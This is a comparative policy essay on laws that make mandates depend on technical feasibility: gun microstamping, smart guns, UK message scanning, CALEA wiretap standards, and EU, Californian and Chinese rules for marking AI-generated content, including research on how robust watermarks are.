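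A slow department could now delay the mandate as effectively as the manufacturers did. In *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, Cam Edwards (2026), a writer for Bearing Arms, notes that the department had announced no grant or contract by the July 2026 deadline. He infers that it may have missed the date, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The statute sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and missing it does not postpone the ban. However, if nobody supplies affordable components or suitable pistols, the department will have no basis for the finding it must make by July 2027, and the ban will not start. The law requires annual updates after a positive finding but sets no date for another review after a negative one.

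Gun makers also object that a criminal could easily alter or destroy a microstamping pin. The performance standards must deal with legibility after repeated firing. The legislature separately made deliberate removal a crime, punishable by up to six months in jail for a first offence. California can therefore impose the mandate without first showing that the stamp resists tampering. A legislature could treat AI watermarks the same way, by requiring a mark that survives ordinary use and prohibiting people from removing it.

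In September 2026 California adopted another trigger, for technology that stops 3D printers from making guns. An earlier draft would have required a state department to write performance standards and would have banned the sale of printers without the technology after a fixed date. The final law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), instead requires the department to check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether the private standards body ASTM International has published a standard for the technology. If it has, the department has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations. If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

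Kerry Stevenson, who considers reliable detection effectively impossible, pointed out in Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) that ASTM could stop the law from taking effect by doing nothing, since California has no control over its work. Stevenson suspects that legislators wanted this outcome because they could vote for a gun-safety measure and let someone else take the blame for its failure. This is speculation about motives, but the amendment's effect on ASTM's role is clear from the text.

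### New Jersey's smart-gun trigger

A smart gun, or "personalised handgun", is designed to fire only for an authorised user. New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 required all handguns sold in the state to be smart guns within 30 months of smart guns going on sale anywhere in the United States, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Other accounts give the period as three years.

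Under this law, a shop in another state could end the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey by stocking one smart gun model. Opponents of that result therefore had a reason to prevent smart gun sales in any state. *Four new NJ gun laws including revamped push for smart guns*, from the local broadcaster New Jersey 101.5, reports threats to boycott manufacturers. Established gun makers also had a commercial reason to wait, since introducing a smart gun could end their sales of ordinary handguns in New Jersey. A new company that made only smart guns would have profited from the mandate, but it needed shops to sell them, and those shops earned most of their income from ordinary guns.

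The Armatix iP1 exposed the problem in 2014. This pistol, already on sale in Europe, fired only when it received a radio signal from a special watch. MPR News attributed its absence from American shops partly to the New Jersey law. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA (2023)), New Jersey's attorney general decided that year that the iP1 did not meet the statutory definition, because someone not wearing the watch could fire the pistol while the watch was in range. The mandate therefore never took effect. But makers and dealers could not count on such a ruling before offering a smart gun for sale, and they faced the threat of a boycott however the attorney general ruled.

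How much the law delayed smart guns is uncertain, because buyers may not have wanted them or may not have trusted the electronics. Gun-rights groups had an obvious interest in blaming a gun-control law, so it is more telling that supporters of smart guns came to blame it too. In May 2014 the state Senate's majority leader, Loretta Weinberg, said that she and her colleagues would change the law, according to NRA-ILA's *N.J. 'smart gun' law may be reversed* (2014). They did so in 2019, and Fox 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available* reported that the new law's supporters blamed the old mandate for holding up sales across the country.

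The 2019 law (LegiScan, *NJ S101*, 2019) created a commission to set performance standards and approve individual models. Once the commission lists a smart gun on its roster, every firearm retailer must offer at least one for sale but may continue to sell ordinary guns. A sale in another state no longer has legal effect in New Jersey, and a manufacturer that seeks approval does not endanger its other products. Opponents have much less reason to organise a boycott because, at worst, retailers must stock an extra gun.

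The commission has since adopted its standards, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*. A manufacturer still has to apply before retailers have any duty, and no manufacturer has to develop a smart gun. The new law also offers inventors less than the 2002 law, which promised the first successful company a market without ordinary handguns. That promise gave everyone else in the trade a reason to stop that company.

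### Accredited technology in the United Kingdom

The UK faced a similar problem with software that detects child sexual abuse material in private messages. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company running the service cannot inspect it in transit. One proposed solution is "client-side scanning", in which software checks an image on the user's device before encryption.

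Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to send a notice to a particular company if Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate. For abuse material, a notice can impose either of two duties on a messaging service:

- The company must use "accredited technology" to find and remove the material, or to prevent users from encountering it, in public or private communications.
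- The company must use its "best endeavours to develop or source" technology that achieves this and meets the government's standards.

Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits technology by certifying that it meets minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State, a government minister, approves and publishes those standards on Ofcom's advice. The act refers to the standards in force "for the time being", so the minister can revise them without new legislation.

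In September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was technically feasible, and could not require the use of technology if nothing suitable existed. The words "technically feasible" do not appear in the sections of the act that govern these notices. His statement fits the duty to use accredited technology, because without an accredited product Ofcom has nothing to impose, but not the duty to develop technology, which Parliament wrote for cases where no suitable product is ready. Under that second duty, Ofcom must consider the state of the technology when it sets the company's deadlines, but it can still issue a notice when the technology is immature.

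The accreditation test also leaves out the main technical dispute, which is whether the software preserves encryption. It measures how accurately the software detects illegal content. When Ofcom decides whether to require an accredited product, it must consider the risk of breaching privacy law, the effect on free expression, and whether something less intrusive would work. The act removes these three matters from those Ofcom must particularly consider before ordering a company to develop technology, perhaps because nobody can assess the side effects of a product that does not exist.

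The preparations took almost three years. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) ran from December 2024 to March 2025. In May 2026 Ofcom published guidance on its powers and advised the government on the accuracy standards. Ofcom favoured accreditation through audits and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

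Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* describes an accreditation scheme as necessary before Ofcom can issue notices. The act requires accreditation only for technology that a company is ordered to use, so Ofcom could arguably order a company to develop technology before the scheme is in place. Before issuing a first notice of either kind, Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert, warn the company and give it time to respond.

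Ofcom has been cautious in its codes of practice, which are separate from these notices. In rules finalised on 16 November 2026, it told large platforms to look for previously unknown abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. For encrypted group chats, platforms may rely on outward signs such as a group's profile picture or description. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom rejected calls for scanning on phones because it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Parliament must still approve the rules, which would take effect in February 2027. The rules do not settle whether a notice could require a messaging company to add scanning to its own app.

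### Who controls the condition

The laws differ in who can delay the mandate, who certifies that the condition is met, and who has to produce the technology.

| Law | Who can delay the mandate | Who certifies | Who must develop the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| California microstamping, 2007 | The patent holder, by restricting licences | Department of Justice, on patents only | Nobody, though new models needed it after 2013 |
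| California microstamping, 2023 | The department, or component makers that do not apply | Department of Justice, on viability and availability | The department must fund a producer |
| California 3D printers, 2026 | ASTM, by publishing no standard | Department of Justice, which checks for a standard | Nobody |
| New Jersey smart guns, 2002 | Anyone able to prevent the first sales | Attorney general | Nobody |
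| New Jersey smart guns, 2019 | Manufacturers that do not apply | State commission | Nobody |
| UK message scanning, 2023 | The minister, Ofcom or software developers | Ofcom or its appointee, on accuracy | A company that receives a development notice |

A trigger works badly when those the mandate would burden can prevent the trigger from being met. New Jersey's 2002 law is the clearest case, because a gun maker could avoid the mandate by not selling the product that would trigger it. Moving certification to a public body does not solve this problem if the body can certify only what industry chooses to offer. California goes further by requiring the state to fund a producer, which lets the state pay for the evidence it needs.

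The British development duty puts the burden on the company instead, but "best endeavours" only requires it to try. A messaging company that objects to scanning may take every step in its notice and still report that nothing works. Ofcom has to specify those steps in advance, so it needs to know a good deal about a technology that the company understands better.

Most of these laws also have few provisions for what happens if a certified technology later fails. The 2007 California statute included no procedure for withdrawing the patent certificate or for suspending the duty if microstamps proved easy to remove. Under the 2023 law, the department must update its finding on availability every year, but the text leaves unclear whether a negative update would lift the sales ban. The UK act deals with failure more directly, by limiting a notice to use accredited technology to 36 months and requiring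 Ofcom to review the technology's effectiveness before the notice ends. Ofcom can then impose different requirements or let the notice lapse, and it can revoke a notice at any time.

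## The duty to mark AI-generated content

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content, under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, began on 2 August 2026, although no single technique could then meet all the article's requirements. The article has no trigger clause and instead deals with this gap through a feasibility clause.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the two sentences at the core of the duty. The first requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. The second requires the technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

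The feasibility clause appears only in the second sentence, so the text, read literally, still requires a provider that cannot make a robust mark to apply some kind of mark.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four requirements:

- Effective: the solution detects the provider's marks and lets people distinguish its AI-generated content from other content.
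- Reliable: it does this accurately under normal conditions, across the kinds of content the system produces.
- Robust: it stays accurate after common alterations, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: it works with other systems, so that people can detect AI-generated content whichever technique the provider used.

The Commission excludes source code and messages that only machines read from the marking duty. Spellchecked and translated text also needs no mark, because the Commission treats these changes as minor, but summaries do need one.

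### What the Commission counts as feasible

In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission describes technical feasibility as objective and independent of a provider's own resources. A solution is feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology and engineering practices. A start-up that cannot build a watermark must therefore find one elsewhere, for example by using a model whose developer has built one in. But no provider has to use a solution that is not yet developed or on the market, so Article 50(2) is not a technology-forcing rule.

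The test still allows some differences between providers, because a solution must be feasible within "the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". This could matter for open-weight models, which users download and run on their own computers. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers controls the step that adds the watermark, but someone who downloads a model may be able to delete that step. The model's developer could argue that a mark that survives such tampering is not feasible for its kind of system, even if hosted services routinely apply marks.

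Providers must adapt their marks in a "timely and proportionate manner" as the state of the art advances. A better watermark can therefore raise what the law requires of the whole industry without an amendment. However, the companies that run the most popular systems strongly influence what counts as good practice. If one of them invents a better watermark and keeps it secret, its competitors may have nothing new to adopt.

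Cost can lower the duty too. The Commission accepts that the cost of a technique may be disproportionate if it does little to help people recognise AI-generated content. This compares costs with benefits, which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to do under OSHA's feasibility clause. The Commission gives three narrow cases:

- Metadata alone, a weaker form of marking, may be enough for an AI system inside a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the product.
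- Strictly technical output needs no mark if only a limited group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will use it and safeguards prevent wider sharing.
- Content that a game or virtual-reality application generates in real time, and that nobody records, may go unmarked if marking is not feasible. The people who see it must learn in another way that AI produced it.

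The last case is legally awkward because the first sentence of Article 50(2) has no feasibility limit. The Commission in effect lets providers omit the mark altogether when marking is infeasible, although it requires another form of disclosure instead. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

National market surveillance authorities will usually make the first decision on feasibility. The Commission's AI Office makes it for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, including many of the best-known chatbots. The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

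### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) alone does not specify whether a provider needs one mark or several. The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, is clearer on this point. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, academia, governments and elsewhere.

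The Code is voluntary, but Article 50(7) gives it legal significance if the Commission finds it adequate. The Commission's opinion and the assessment by the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, were both favourable. The law firm Morais Leitão dates them to 8 July and 9 July respectively. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it could have written binding common rules.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance, but supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow it. Providers that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess these methods individually. In the guidelines, it suggests that these providers compare their measures with the Code point by point, and tells them to expect more requests for information. The Code therefore works like a weaker presumption of conformity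 and sets the benchmark even for companies that do not sign it.

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section on marking, while others signed only the section on visible labels for deepfakes and published text. The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, all known for image generation, are not on the list. They can comply by other means, so their absence is not evidence of a breach.

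### Two layers of marking

For most content, the Code requires two kinds of mark, because each makes up for a weakness of the other.

The first is digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the content. The provider's software records that AI generated an image and adds a signature made with a secret key. Anyone can verify who signed the record and whether it has changed. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and some websites delete metadata when users upload images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, concludes that C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, is the only existing technology that satisfies the Code's wording. The Code does not name C2PA, so another standard could replace it without an amendment.

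The second mark is a hidden watermark in the content itself. It usually carries less information than metadata, but it can survive a screenshot.

| Content | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required if the file format supports it | Required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required, except for very short text |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | Impossible, because plain characters cannot carry metadata | Required |
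| Free-form text of up to 200 tokens | Impossible | Not required |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are about 150 English words. The Code also accepts a single layer for the closed products that the Commission describes.

Providers may add fingerprinting and logging. With fingerprinting, a provider stores a short description of each output and later checks whether a suspicious file matches one. With logging, it keeps a record of the outputs themselves. Neither is enough alone under the Code. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, notes that the first draft required these techniques "where necessary", while the final version makes them optional.

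The Code requires two layers only while no single technique can meet all four requirements. A signatory can replace them with another method, including a newly invented one, or with just one mark, if it proves to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

### Testing and detection

Bontcheva and colleagues set different commitments for accidental damage and deliberate attacks. Signatories commit to making their marks robust against ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, translation, and printing followed by scanning. For removal and forgery, they commit to having the marks' resistance assessed. A general sentence also requires the marks to keep working under attack, but only as far as this is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art.

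The Code sets no maximum error rate. Providers must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards, but they may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could therefore each report a "robust" watermark after testing it against attacks of very different strength. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) considers this lack of common tests one of the main gaps and expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules. An authority can ask for the documentation and for access to the marking system, but it has no agreed threshold for judging whether a mark is adequate.

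People need a detection tool to read a hidden mark, so providers must also offer one, normally free of charge. They may restrict the tool for free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because its results are less certain. A teacher or a voter may therefore be unable to check a suspicious text, even if it carries a watermark. Providers must lift this restriction once more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

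Each company's detector generally finds only that company's watermark. IPTC points out that fact-checkers therefore have to upload an image to one provider's system after another. Signatories of the Code have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors. They can use a common interface that sends queries to the right detector, a public signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use, a detector shared by several companies, or something comparable. According to Freshfields, the Code's second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. The final Code makes this one option among several.

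### The December deadline

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). The amendment that granted these four months also postponed the rules for high-risk AI by well over a year. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark.

On the day the extension ended, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that common EU standards for marking and detection were still unfinished, and that Poland had opened the first national AI enforcement office in the EU on 28 October (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). The law thus became fully applicable before the standards mentioned in Article 50(2) were ready. Providers still had to comply because the provision refers to such standards only as one way of showing the state of the art.

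### How software detects a text watermark

A language model writes by choosing one token after another, often from several that would fit. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes how to hide a statistical pattern in these choices. Before each choice, a secret rule randomly divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the rule can detect it by counting the green tokens.

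Suppose that the rule makes half of all tokens green. Someone who has never heard of the rule will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, give or take a few. The detector measures how far the actual number, *g*, lies above the number expected in a text of *n* tokens:

z = (g − 0.5n) / √(0.25n)

The result, the z-score, is the distance from chance in standard deviations. The table shows three invented cases.

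| Text | Length in tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked text | 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 | 5.7 |
| The same text after rewriting | 200 | 115 (57.5%) | 100 | 2.1 |
| Short watermarked text | 25 | 17.5 on average (70%) | 12.5 | 2.0 |

The first score would occur by chance about once in 100 million texts. Scores of 2 or more occur in roughly 2% of texts without a watermark. A university that treated a score of 2 or more as proof would wrongly accuse more than 20,000 students for every million honest essays. If it required a score of 4, it would wrongly accuse about 30, but the detector would miss both the rewritten text and the short one.

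Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If 70% of its tokens are green, a text reaches a score of 4 after 100 tokens. After the rewriting in the example, it would need about 710 tokens. The cut-off at 200 tokens therefore has a statistical basis and leaves a margin for texts with a weaker pattern. Such texts are common because a model has few choices of wording when it states a date or quotes a law.

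The exemption still covers much of the text that could mislead people. Most product reviews, social media posts and comments are shorter than 150 words, so a campaign could use a compliant chatbot to write thousands of them without any watermarks.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) recounts a dispute that began after Anthropic announced a watermark for text from future Claude models. Some critics object that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Anthropic said the watermark would have no practical effect on quality. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied to the critics that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers.

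The best evidence on quality supports her. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind test on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, in which users rated responses with and without a watermark about equally. Google was testing its own product, and a quick rating may miss subtle differences, but a serious loss of quality would probably have shown up in a sample that large.

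### How well marks survive

Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in *Missing the Mark* and found adequate watermarking in only 38% of them. The technology was already available, so the low figure supports the case for a legal duty, but it does not show how many systems comply now.

Text watermarks can survive substantial rewriting if the text is long enough. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase watermarked passages thoroughly. The detector needed an average of 800 tokens to recognise the watermark, at a threshold that would wrongly flag one text in 100,000. Few ordinary emails or school essays are that long.

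Hidden marks in images have done badly against skilled attackers:

- Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, tested a general method of removal on seven watermarking schemes. It needed no access to the detectors and no knowledge of how each scheme worked. Even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of the images afterwards.
- At a 2024 competition, researchers tried to remove watermarks without visibly damaging the images. Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, report that their winning entry removed 95.7%.

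These attacks suggest that a determined person with the right skills can remove many hidden marks, and once someone turns such a method into an easy tool, others will not need those skills. But experts carried out the attacks, mostly on published schemes, and companies keep many details of their own watermarks secret. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether a commercial watermark survives cropping or compression, which is all that most users will do to an image.

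Watermarks can also be forged. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed that an attacker could learn enough about several text watermarks to imitate or remove them. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. An imitated watermark could make a genuine document look AI-generated, so a politician might use one to discredit an authentic leak. Signed metadata is harder to forge because the forger needs the provider's secret key.

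Watermarking may also have a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proved that no watermark can resist every attack if the attacker can judge the quality of an output and make small random changes that often preserve that quality. Both assumptions seem realistic for much text and many images, and better AI tools make them more so. If they hold, a legal requirement for a mark that nobody can ever remove would be impossible to meet, even if the legislature delayed it.

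### The EU duty if watermarks fail

If a new tool breaks one company's watermark but not competing marks, the company's duty does not change. It must fix or replace its watermark, because feasibility is judged objectively and the competing marks show that something better is available. The Code supports this by requiring signatories to keep testing and to correct shortcomings that they or credible outsiders identify.

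Conversely, if a tool could break every known watermark, the second sentence of Article 50(2) would require much less, because providers do not have to achieve robustness that is technically impossible. The first sentence would still require a mark. For images, audio and video, providers would keep signing metadata, which would identify content from honest users but do little against people who remove the metadata, for example by taking a screenshot.

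The consequences for free-form text would be more serious, because it has no metadata to fall back on. A regulator could accept that marking had become infeasible, much as the European Commission already does for some real-time content. Or it could ask providers to keep logs of chatbot output and let people check whether a passage matches them. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, list logging and fingerprints among the possible techniques. Logging would keep text detectable without a hidden pattern, but the provider would have to retain what its users had generated, which may include medical questions or private letters. Heavy rewriting could also prevent a match.

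The Commission has set a review of the Code at least every two years, and the AI Office may facilitate updates sooner. The Commission has also promised to review the guidelines as soon as necessary. Neither text expires, so signatories could keep applying watermarks that no longer work until someone revised the Code. The authorities would have grounds to object only if a better method had become feasible.

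### California's "extraordinarily difficult to remove"

California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942 of 2024, sets a more ambitious standard. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Each output must contain a "latent disclosure", a hidden record of the provider, the system and the time of creation. This record must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible", and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. The provider must also offer a free tool that detects it.

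A second law, Assembly Bill 853 of 2025, moved the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply in the EU. It also requires large online platforms, from 2027, to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications and tell users about it. As far as technically feasible, platforms may not knowingly remove this data. From 2028, it requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to give users the option of adding a similar record to authentic images and recordings.

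California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult" suggests a higher standard than the EU's "robust", but the feasibility clause makes the two standards similar. If Zhang and colleagues are right that a permanent watermark is not feasible, providers need only use the most durable mark that is feasible. California's clause does not mention cost, so a Californian provider has a weaker argument than a European one for rejecting a better watermark because it is expensive.

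The reference to industry standards can have the opposite effect. It names no standard or edition, so it works as a dynamic reference. A standard may become widely accepted because it is cheap and convenient. C2PA metadata is a natural candidate, even though it is easy to delete. Since the act requires both durability and consistency with standards, a provider should not be able to rely on metadata alone when a compatible and more durable mark is feasible. The state's lawyers would probably have to prove this in court, because no agency is responsible for setting a minimum level of robustness. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

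If all watermarks failed, the Californian duty would require only a hidden record that software can read and people can easily remove. California's other rules would still help prevent careless or commercial removal, even without better watermarks. Platforms would have to preserve the metadata they receive, whereas the European Commission only encourages them to do so under Article 50. A provider that licenses its system to another company must also require that company to keep the disclosure function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it.

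### China's fixed labels

China chose labeling methods that already worked. Four government bodies issued its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Providers must add two kinds of label. Explicit labels, which people can see or hear, apply to content that might mislead the public, such as realistic faces, voices and chatbot text. Implicit labels in a file's metadata identify the content as AI-generated, name the provider and give a reference number. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

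The standard is much more exact than the EU's Code. For example, the text of a label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side is long. An inspector can easily measure this, and providers cannot plausibly claim that it is infeasible.

Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata of uploaded files. If they find an implicit label, they must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If they find neither a label nor a declaration but detect other traces of AI, they must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Platforms can therefore still warn users about a file that has lost its label, although the "suspected" category relies on detection software, which can make mistakes.

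The Measures also prohibit people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from providing tools to do so. Users may ask a provider for content without an explicit label, but the provider must first set out the user's responsibilities and then keep records for at least six months. The authorities can use those records to trace an unlabelled image, a practice that would be harder to reconcile with European privacy law.

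The mandatory parts of the Chinese duty do not rely on watermarks, so the duty would remain almost unchanged even if watermarks failed completely. The drawback is that when watermarks improve, a provider that meets the standard does not have to adopt a more durable mark until the government revises the text. The Measures refer to mandatory national standards without fixing an edition, so the government can raise the requirement by replacing the standard. Until it does, anyone prepared to break the law can crop out a visible label and delete the metadata.

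## Industry standards in US wiretap and copyright law

In two laws of the 1990s, the US Congress left the technical details to the industries concerned, whereas China's government writes its own labelling standard. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required telephone companies to keep court-ordered wiretaps possible as their networks changed, and the industry published a standard in just over three years. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) relied on copyright owners and internet companies to agree on technical measures against piracy, but by 2022 they had not agreed on any.

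### The wiretap duty

Wiretaps worked well on ordinary telephone lines, but mobile networks could handle only a limited number of wiretaps at once, and features such as call forwarding made it harder to follow a suspect's calls. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the FBI gave Congress 183 examples in which technology had kept agencies from fully carrying out authorised surveillance.

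Section 103 of CALEA requires a carrier to be able to isolate a target's calls and deliver them to the police. The carrier must also supply "call-identifying information", such as the number called, if it is reasonably available. It must do both without exposing communications that the court order does not cover. The act does not let the police dictate the design of equipment. Carriers originally had until 25 October 1998 to comply, and could face fines of up to $10,000 a day if they did not.

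Section 107, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, connects this general duty to technical standards through three rules:

- Safe harbour: a carrier meets the duty if it follows a publicly available standard that an industry association or standards body has adopted for the purpose.
- Missing standard: if no standard exists, carriers may still launch new services, but they must also still meet the duty.
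- Repair: if industry produces no standard, or if a government agency or "any other person" considers the standard deficient, they can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to set one by rule.

The FCC's version must use cost-effective methods, protect communications that the police have no authority to intercept, and limit the cost to residential customers. It must also encourage new technology and give carriers reasonable time to adapt.

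A carrier may ignore the industry standard and develop its own solution, but then it has to show that the solution meets section 103. The industry had good reason to write a standard because it gave carriers legal certainty about a duty they already had.

### J-STD-025 and the FBI's list

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an accredited standards body, developed the standard, J-STD-025, during two years of proceedings and negotiations with the FBI. TIA published it jointly with another industry body in December 1997. The FBI and the Justice Department complained that it lacked nine functions, which became known as the "punch list".

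The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that the standard already gave the police too much information. It objected to a function that reported which antenna a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call. It also objected to the rules for networks that send messages in small packets, each containing an address and a piece of the content. Carriers said they could not separate the addresses from the content, so police with permission to see only the addresses might receive both.

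This mattered because American law sets very different conditions for the two kinds of information. The police need a warrant based on probable cause to listen to a call, but an officer can collect the numbers dialled just by certifying that they are relevant to a criminal investigation. A broad definition of call-identifying information could therefore let the police collect more information under the easier procedure.

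The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1998) extended the compliance deadline to 30 June 2000 for the whole industry while the standard was still in dispute. The FBI had objected that a missing standard was no excuse under section 107. The FCC agreed, but granted the extension because no equipment capable of meeting the duty would be ready in time. In practice, the lack of equipment was hard to separate from the missing standard. Lucent and Ericsson, for example, said that further development would waste resources until the dispute was settled.

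The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) settled the petitions by keeping both functions that the civil liberties group opposed and adding six of the nine on the FBI's list. The other three would mainly have helped the police check that a wiretap was working properly, which section 103 does not require.

The FCC sent the standard back to TIA's committee, where carriers, manufacturers and law enforcement agencies all had votes, and gave it seven months to draft the changes. The revised standard came out in May 2000, about two months late.

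### The appeal court's ruling

Industry associations and civil liberties groups challenged the order. In August 2000 the D.C. Circuit struck down four of the added functions because the FCC had not justified them properly.

The main problem was CALEA's definition of call-identifying information as information that identifies the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication. In its standard, the industry interpreted these words as referring to telephone numbers. The FCC applied them to busy signals and to callers being placed on hold, but did not explain why or say what was wrong with the industry's definitions. Judge David Tatel wrote that Congress had given industry "the first crack at developing standards". The FCC could change a standard only if it first identified a deficiency.

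The FCC had also failed to explain its view of the costs. Five suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the original standard and another $414 million from the punch list. The FCC considered the extra cost of each function "not so exorbitant" as to rule it out, but gave no test for what would count as exorbitant. When the judges asked whether a 90% increase would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer could only reply that this was a matter of drawing a line.

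The last defect concerned privacy. After a call connects, the caller may dial another telephone number, as with a calling card, or enter a bank account or prescription number. The FCC required carriers to be able to supply all these digits under the easier procedure. It admitted that this raised privacy concerns but did not explain how its rule would protect the private digits.

The court upheld the antenna and packet functions. The FCC had given better reasons for these, and its poor cost analysis did not affect them because the industry had put them in its own standard.

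The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) then reinstated all four functions, with fuller reasons, and set a deadline of 30 June 2002. AT&T and other companies had urged the FCC to defer to the engineers who wrote the standard. The Justice Department replied that engineers know how to implement a legal requirement but have no special expertise in what the law requires. The FCC also rejected deference, reasoning that Congress had given it a role specifically for cases where industry and other interested parties disagreed.

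| Function on the FBI's list | FCC, 1999 | D.C. Circuit, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of conference calls set up by the target | Required | Not challenged | Required |
| Who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call | Required | Struck down | Required |
| Target's use of features such as call forwarding | Required | Struck down | Required |
| Network signals such as busy tones | Required | Struck down | Required |
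| Timing information that matches call data to content | Required | Not challenged | Required |
| Digits dialled after a call connects | Required | Struck down | Required |
| Three status checks on the wiretap and the target's service | Rejected | Not challenged | Not required |

The procedure let the FCC correct a standard it considered too weak, and the court made the FCC give proper reasons for its corrections. But the procedure was slow, and carriers did not have to provide the added functions until more than seven and a half years after Congress passed the act.

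### Relief when compliance is not "reasonably achievable"

CALEA also contains a feasibility clause, separate from the safe harbour. Under section 109, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable" for particular equipment installed after 1 January 1995. The FCC has a year to decide. It must consider whether compliance would cause significant difficulty or expense, and weigh eleven factors, including public safety, privacy, competition and the carrier's finances.

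The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) explains that a carrier that wins can ask the Justice Department to pay the additional cost of making compliance achievable. If the department refuses, the law treats the carrier as compliant for that equipment until the carrier replaces or substantially upgrades it.

The government can therefore pay for a wiretap function that a carrier cannot reasonably afford. OSHA, by contrast, had to set limits that an industry could meet at its own expense. Paying for compliance also makes the government consider whether the function is worth the money, but the safety benefit may be lost if it decides not to pay.

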